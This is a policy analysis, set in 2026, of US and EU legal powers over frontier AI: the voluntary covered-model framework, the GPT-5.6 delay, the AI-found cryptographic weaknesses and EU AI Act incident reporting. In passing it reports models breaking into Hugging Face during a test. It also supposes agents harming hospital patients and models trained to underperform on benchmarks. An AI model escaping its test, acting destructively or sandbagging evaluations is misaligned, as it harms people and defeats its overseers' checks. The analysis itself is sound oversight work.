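On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. Most of it is about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also emphasizes keeping foreign adversaries from stealing or copying American models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

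The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- testing companies' defences together
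- helping to vet staff
- researching security measures that companies couldn't develop alone
- protecting data centres against physical and online attacks
- giving technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

Vetting might have caught someone like Ding, whose outside jobs Google didn't know about, and better-protected data centres would make theft harder for a foreign intelligence service. But a company can decline all of these measures, and Trump didn't require companies that accept them to report a theft. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", including the response to data loss, but never uses the term again. Officials may have covered the subject in the classified annex that Trump also ordered.

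The partnerships are also meant to deal with malicious distillation. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation. It would probably also be harder to prosecute than the theft of files, because a rival collects answers that the developer itself provides.

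Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the attorney general and the FBI director, but not the commerce secretary, whose department contains both BIS and CAISI. Under the memorandum, agencies need to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". If weights were stolen, the NSA could therefore be helping the developer secure its servers before BIS, which investigates export violations, had heard about the theft.

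## What could the US do about a dangerous capability before any harm?

The US government can ask a developer to hold back a dangerous model or line of research, and in 2026 the leading developers mostly agreed to do so. No statute clearly lets the government require it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closest to a formal procedure, but it is voluntary and was designed for one kind of danger, a model's ability to hack. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, officials would have even less guidance.

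### Covered frontier models

The order told the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model crosses it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate".

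A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get early access.

Under the White House text, the 30 days are counted back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. Most summaries count back from the public launch, which can be much later. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January under the White House text. Counting from the public launch, the government would wait until 2 March, when the banks were already using it.

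President Biden's order of October 2023 compelled developers of very large models to notify the government before training and to share their safety tests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It didn't ask for the models themselves. Trump rescinded it when he took office. His own order asks developers for more but is voluntary. He nearly signed a similar draft on 21 May, but pulled back because he worried that it would make the US less competitive.

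### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to design the evaluation framework, and the White House said they had met the deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House showed it to companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August. Nobody could scan or photograph the document. A month later, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that the companies were essentially working from memory.

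People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", and one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". "National security risks" sounds broader than hacking.

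While the government has a model, it is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, so a developer that disagrees with the result of the review may again have trouble finding out whom to persuade.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. But an early check matters most for these models, because nobody can recall their weights once they are released. The framework also can't do much about foreign developers. Joseph Hoefer, who advises clients on AI policy at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

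Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. This timing makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will get, but a developer may use a model internally long before launch. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the government might not yet have received them. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

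### What designation changes in law

Designation has no direct legal consequence for a developer. Under section 3(c) of the order, section 3 can't be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit to develop or release a model. A developer could release a covered model the day after the NSA director designated it without penalty under the order. In practice, designation mainly affects defenders, because Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and others get access to covered models where appropriate.

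But section 3(c) gives developers only limited protection. It creates no new licensing power, but another part of the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the clause does not mention export controls, and calls a designated model "a strong candidate" for them. If BIS sent another is-informed letter, it could cite the NSA director's designation as evidence of the danger. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may therefore help justify restricting it.

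The developer also couldn't sue the government for breaking the promise in section 3(c), because the order creates no rights that a court can enforce. The developer would instead have to argue that the agency lacked authority under the export laws.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

The government held back a model before the framework existed. In June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first of its kind before a launch. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were still under export controls that day, so OpenAI had a recent example of how the government might respond to a refusal.

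OpenAI's tests had put the model below its highest danger level for hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of graphics chip time to look for weaknesses. It still agreed to the limited release, but said this wasn't how it preferred to launch models.

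The public launch came on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. Reports conflict on who, if anyone, approved it. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* names the Commerce Department, which had done further testing, while Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, names the White House. Both relied on Axios. A White House official then told Axios that the administration hadn't given OpenAI a "green light", because the company didn't need permission (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

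The official was right that the law did not require OpenAI to wait. Nobody has cited a statute that did, and OpenAI described the limited release as a response to a request. But a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said the US government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that its next big model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This time the company announced the restriction under its own safety policy. The government doesn't appear to have said whether the NSA director has designated Astra or any other model.

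### The cryptographic findings

The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are the clearest example so far of a dangerous capability discovered before any known harm. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

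The companies told the US government first, although no federal law is known to have required it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer, and that they informed both the NSA and CAISI. They consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

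The two companies didn't publicly disclose their methods, the affected algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates.

The NSA warned the public on 2 December and urged a faster move to the newer standards. Eight technology companies backed the advice that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

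Britain gave the first outside confirmation a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA. The prime minister's office agreed that the risk could be serious but said it was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

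### Did the NSA compel anyone to stop?

The NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three agreed, according to two people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. One of the two people said Anthropic had been waiting since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had paused.

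The joint statement mentions neither a pause nor an order, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that the companies weren't entirely happy with the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results.

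Reuters' sources said the NSA had sent AI companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, let the agency see significant findings first and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or how many companies they would cover.

Binding rules of this kind would have no obvious legal basis. The government normally requires clearances from people who handle its secrets, often under a contract. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A proof that a company's model produces on the company's own computers doesn't obviously qualify. But if the company agreed to do the research for the NSA, the results could become classified, and the company's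 foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest, because the agency both breaks foreign codes and protects American networks. It could use a new weakness for spying while the public still relied on the affected system. In December it chose to warn people, but a company that reported a finding under the draft rules would have no guarantee that the agency would do so again.

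Cryptography may not be the only subject of such requests. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several", which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or the legal authority. This fits the June order if the developers agreed each time, but otherwise it looks very much like the compulsory preclearance that section 3(c) does not authorise.

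### Emergency statutes

Presidents have many emergency powers, but Congress created them for problems such as hostile foreign governments and wartime shortages. Officials who wanted to stop an AI model that hadn't yet harmed anyone would have to adapt one of these powers.

| Law | What triggers it | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | It covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and exempts "informational materials" |
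| Defense Production Act | The president finds that national defence requires certain goods or services, or officials need information about an industry | Congress designed it to get things made, and it has no express power to stop a model |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent, and a defence agency believes that publishing the invention would harm national security | A company can avoid it by not applying for a patent |
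| Atomic Energy Act | Someone is about to reveal secret data on nuclear weapons or material | It doesn't cover hacking, cryptography or biology |
| Supply-chain-risk laws | Officials find that an adversary could use a supplier's product to spy on or sabotage government systems | They control what the government and its contractors use, so the developer can still sell to others |

IEEPA lets the president act the same day, which makes it seem the most promising option. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury has already used it to restrict cloud services for Russia. An existing emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873, covers foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. But officials designed that order for imports, and the Treasury has no equivalent of BIS's is-informed letter. The customer who sued over Fable also argued that the model and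 its answers are informational materials, which IEEPA protects.

To use IEEPA, a president would also have to explain how an American company testing its own model in California involves a foreign threat. The best argument might be that foreign spies are trying to steal the model. Courts may be wary of reading the act more broadly, since the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it doesn't let the president impose tariffs.

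The Defense Production Act would be more useful for getting information than for stopping a model. Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting requirement, and a president could use it again to demand test results from every frontier developer. The act lets the government put its own orders first and allocate scarce materials, but to control distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence. A hosted model that millions of people can use at once is hard to call scarce. Most of the act is temporary, so officials would need to check that Congress had kept the relevant part in force.

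The NSA has applied the Invention Secrecy Act to cryptography before. In 1978, the computer scientist George Davida applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order, which the government lifted within months after academics protested. The act would be even less useful against the December findings, because a developer gains little by patenting a way to break codes, and pure mathematics generally can't be patented.

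The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to a ban on dangerous knowledge. Under the act, data about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. If tests showed that a model could produce a workable bomb design, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the developer from releasing it. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Lawyers would argue over whether offering a model that might produce such data counts as revealing it.

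Supply-chain-risk laws apply only to threats to government systems, not to threats to the public. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the administration labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and barred it from selling to the government. This hurt Anthropic's government business, but the company could still release Fable to everyone else four months later.

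### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear secrets. Developers would have to take part before deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and give the department anything it asked for, including the model's weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

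The programme would examine dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile governments or terrorists. The bill makes participation compulsory but doesn't clearly let the department keep a model off the market if it does badly. The bill's threshold is the same as California's and has the same weakness.

The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January. The separate Senate bill, still under negotiation in September 2026, would go further by letting the government block unsafe models.

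### Should Congress create a power to stop a model early?

The government is already stopping models and research, but the system depends on companies wanting to stay in its "good graces", as a source told Axios. The practical argument for a statute is that it could limit these stops as well as authorize them. Congress could define the capabilities that justify a stop, name one official to order it and let it last, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it. The developer could get a quick hearing, as an airline does when the FAA suspends its certificate in an emergency.

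False alarms are hard to avoid when nobody has been hurt. GPT-5.6 may have been one, since the government let it launch after two weeks and published no finding against it, but the testing may have led to fixes that nobody has mentioned. A two-week delay is a small harm compared with a wave of attacks on hospitals, but the harm would grow if every new model had to wait. As capabilities improve, all new models would eventually cross a fixed threshold, including models no more dangerous than ones anybody can download. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring officials to show that a model would add substantially to what attackers can already do.

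Some secrecy is sensible, because attackers would learn what to try from a published hacking benchmark, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These reasons don't explain why the White House has also kept the procedure secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A statute could make the legal test and the deadlines public while keeping the benchmark classified.

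Secrecy also caused confusion in December. The NSA issued its warning without details, two days after Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against the newer cryptographic standards. Many people couldn't tell whether the two were connected until Whitehouse explained they weren't. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

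Political misuse is a more serious objection, given the administration's dispute with Anthropic. An official with the power to stop models on classified evidence could use it against a company that had annoyed the president. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a related worry among smaller and open-source developers that the framework will favour closed models from the large companies that helped to shape it. But informal pressure is at least as easy to abuse, and developers can't appeal against it. A statute would be safer if judges could see the classified evidence and officials had to report each use of the power to Congress. Without those protections, it might only make the pressure harder to resist.

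The remaining objection is that the US would lose its lead. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The objection is strong against a long ban on research, since a foreign team can rediscover a mathematical weakness without stealing anything. It is weaker against a short delay to a hosted model, because the developer can keep improving the model during the delay.

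A pause in research is most useful if defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. If Anthropic made its discovery by October and the 90-day estimate applies to this kind of work, a Chinese developer could make the same discovery by January.

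## What must a developer tell the EU, and how soon?

The EU's AI Act imposes a general reporting duty that US federal law lacks. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Most leading developers have agreed to report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A dangerous capability that hasn't yet harmed anyone doesn't count as a serious incident, so the AI Office may not hear about it until the developer releases the model.

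### Which models and companies the duty covers

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore do large-scale damage, for example to public health or security.

Officials can't easily measure this, so the Act presumes it of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because the model has many users or acts very autonomously, as PrivacyWeb explains.

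The threshold may already cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow them. Their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (text annotated by Osborne Clarke, 2026). OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou therefore have the same duty as Mistral in Paris if their models qualify.

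The Act is less clear about whether a developer must report harm that a model causes before its release. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But its introductory text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't themselves create duties, so a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test could argue that it didn't have to report the incident.

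Wilson Sonsini says models launched before 2 August 2025 generally don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. These include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which the drafters had named as examples of the models they had in mind.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

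- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than the one in California and New York. One death is enough, nobody needs to have lost control of the model, and the model's contribution can be indirect. The exception is infrastructure, where the disruption must be "irreversible". If a model blacked out a city for one night, the disruption would be serious but perhaps not irreversible. The developer would then have to report it only if the blackout also killed somebody or caused another of the listed harms.

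The definition fits stolen weights badly. It concerns AI systems, and the Commission's FAQ explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A file of weights on a thief's hard disk is therefore not a system, unlike an agent running hospital equipment. The definition also doesn't mention theft or cybersecurity.

### The deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It doesn't give a number of days, but the safety chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The European Commission (2025) published the code that July.

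| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A developer can't avoid this duty by not looking for incidents, because it has to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also has to make it easier for users and business customers to report problems.

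The Hugging Face break-in shows how much it matters when the deadline starts running. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own test, so under the five-day deadline its report would have been due on 25 July 2026, two weeks after the attack began. OpenAI had told the public by then, but a public statement doesn't replace a report to the AI Office.

OpenAI could also have disputed that it owed a report. The Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, but under its glossary the Act's definitions take priority, and the Act's definition of "serious incident" requires one of the four listed harms. A developer whose weights were stolen could make the same argument until somebody misused them. The AI Office could reply that the theft is itself serious harm to the developer's property, and that the Code expressly mentions stolen weights. That reply seems fairly strong against a company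 that signed the Code, but weaker against one that didn't.

Unlike the laws in California and New York, the Code has no 24-hour rule for imminent danger. If an agent had killed three patients and was still running in other hospitals, its developer could wait ten days to report the deaths and still meet the Code's deadline. Waiting that long might still break the Act, since ten days could easily be an "undue delay" while patients remained at risk.

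After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years.

### What the template asks for

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). It follows the Code, which asks for the following in the first report:

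- when the incident began and ended
- what harm it did, and to whom
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and what material documents its role
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do.

The developer can leave gaps in the first report if it says that the report is incomplete. Later reports add an analysis of the cause, including the prompts and any safeguards that failed. They also describe any related pattern the developer has noticed, such as earlier near misses.

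Unlike California, the EU asks developers what the authorities should do. In an emergency, the answer may be the most useful part of the report, since the developer might know, for example, which other hospitals use the same agent. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, suggests adding a field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

Companies that sign the Code acknowledge that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal wonders whether this will hold in practice. Developers also have reason to question it, because several US states have used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court.

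### Who signed, and what binds the others

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either, although the Commission says new signatories may take time to appear.

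Article 55 still binds companies that didn't sign. They have to show that they comply in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If Meta took three weeks to report a death, it would have to explain why that wasn't an undue delay, and the AI Office could point to the ten-day deadline that Meta's competitors had accepted. But if the model was open-weight, Meta might learn of a death late because it can't monitor downloaded copies.

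Signing the code gives a developer only partial protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The same passage says that companies should be able to rely on a code the Commission has judged adequate, as it has this one. A signatory that reports by the code's deadlines is therefore in a good position, but the AI Office could still find that it should have reported sooner.

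### A death, a near miss and a test result

Suppose a man in Lyon kills three people with a chemical that a frontier model taught him to make. The deaths would very likely count as a serious incident under the EU's rules because the model indirectly led to them, and a signatory would have ten days to report them. The developer might object that the model hadn't malfunctioned and had only answered a question, but that would be hard to defend if the model's safeguards were supposed to block the answer. If the same thing happened in Ohio, the developer probably wouldn't have to tell California or New York.

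Neither Article 55 nor the definition requires the victims to be in the EU. On a literal reading, the developer might therefore have to report the Ohio poisoning to the EU, though not to California. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published that September, covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

Suppose an engineer stops an agent moments before it turns off a ward's ventilators. The Code calls this a near miss, because a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The developer doesn't have to file an incident report. But it must update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable, if the near miss seriously undermines that explanation. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and then five business days to share it, so the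 AI Office might hear within a week or two, or much later.

The process is similar for a dangerous capability found in testing. If tests show that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen, nobody has been harmed and there is no incident to report. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office might therefore not receive the full report until Europeans had been using the model for three weeks.

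The Code is stricter about models that people already use. A developer that plans to make such a model more capable, perhaps by giving it new tools, must reassess the model's risks and update the Model Report before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

These rules probably didn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to tell the AI Office about their cryptographic findings, which came from testing unreleased models. Even when the companies release those models, the AI Office may not get full details, because the Code lets signatories redact a Model Report where their own country's national security laws require it. The US government could therefore keep the most important part from the AI Office by lawfully classifying it. Developers may redact incident reports,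 however, only to comply with EU law.

### The other reports an incident can set off

An incident may also trigger reports under other EU rules, often from a different company and to a different body.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | First deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system that causes a serious incident | A national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, but not yet in practice |
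| NIS2 Directive | An organisation in a listed sector, such as health or energy, that suffers a significant cyber incident | The national cyber response team or another national authority | 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer whose software or device has a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or suffers a severe security incident | The national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
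| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An organisation responsible for personal data, after a breach that may put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours |

Suppose criminals use a hosted model to break into a hospital in Hamburg. They copy patients' records and shut down the hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The hospital has 24 hours to warn Germany's cybersecurity agency and 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the criminals exploited a flaw in commercial software, the manufacturer must report this within 24 hours of learning of it. That duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026.

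The model's developer must tell the AI Office about the cyberattack within five days of learning of the model's role. If the damage to the hospital's systems is irreversible, the developer may have only two days. German officials would therefore probably hear of the attack before the AI Office does, from a hospital that may not know the criminals used AI.

The GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act could also apply to the developer itself. Under the GDPR, if hackers stole its users' chat logs, the developer would normally have to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours. A coding app that customers install on their computers is probably a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a model they reach only through a website may not be.

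Article 73 would add little at present. It requires incident reports for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. In July 2026 legislators postponed most of the rules for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They didn't postpone Article 73 by name, but it can hardly work until the classification rules apply.

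Once it does, most Article 73 reports will go to national market surveillance authorities (Latham & Watkins, 2025). The July amendments make an exception for many systems that a company builds on its own model. The company will report incidents in those systems to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is located. If a US developer has its representative in Ireland and its system harms someone in Greece, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority, but the amendments don't expressly require it to tell the Greek one.

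The Commission doesn't always need a report to find out about a problem, because some harms, unlike a theft of model weights, are visible to the public. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, after sexually explicit images manipulated with the company's Grok tool appeared on the site. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the material may have included child sexual abuse images.

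### Can the public see the reports?

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the AI Office must treat the incident reports it receives as confidential. The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports where needed to manage risk, but doesn't require them to publish anything from an incident report. It also doesn't provide for anonymised annual summaries like those California must produce from January.

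Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a developer has ever filed a report under Article 55, or whether it met the deadline. A journalist could request a report under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests.

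## What can the EU order, and how quickly?

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a frontier model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and doesn't appear to have used the strongest of them by early December. In an emergency, the Commission could probably issue an order within days of learning about the problem, but an ordinary case would take months.

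Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to act.

### From a letter to a recall

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires developers to keep, or for anything else it needs to check whether the developer is complying. The Commission sets the deadline, and the Act prescribes no minimum, so in an emergency the Commission could ask for an answer very quickly.

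If the answers aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the AI Office ask for the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The AI Office can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. CAISI can't demand any of this in the US.

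Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the Act's rules on documentation, copyright and legal representatives
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The article sets the fewest written conditions for the harshest measures. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, but the article doesn't expressly require one before a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, EU courts expect measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would need good evidence before it recalled a model that millions of people use.

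The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model, giving misleading information or breaking the Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

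A fine is too slow to stop an incident. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. Once fined, the developer can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it.

A deal may be the quickest result. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. No statute gave similar backing to the promises Anthropic made to the US Commerce Department in June.

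### Acting before anyone is hurt

A developer may not have to report a dangerous capability at once, but the Commission can also learn of it from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, even if nobody has been harmed.

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert needs the support of a majority, or at least 31 members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives.

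This procedure could work well for a danger that outside researchers can demonstrate, such as a way around the safeguards of a model already on sale. It is less useful for a danger that is kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of their cryptographic findings from the public, so the panel would have had little to vote on. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but they would first need to suspect a problem.

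Members are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepared an alert on their own initiative would apparently not be paid for it.

### The urgent route

The procedural rules let the Commission order "interim measures" before it opens a formal case. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

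The second condition could be hard to meet, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed the rules. The Commission would probably rely on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If an agent had killed patients in one hospital and was still running in others, the Commission could fairly easily argue that the developer had failed in this duty. That argument would be more difficult to make if the developer had followed the Code of Practice carefully and nobody had foreseen the danger.

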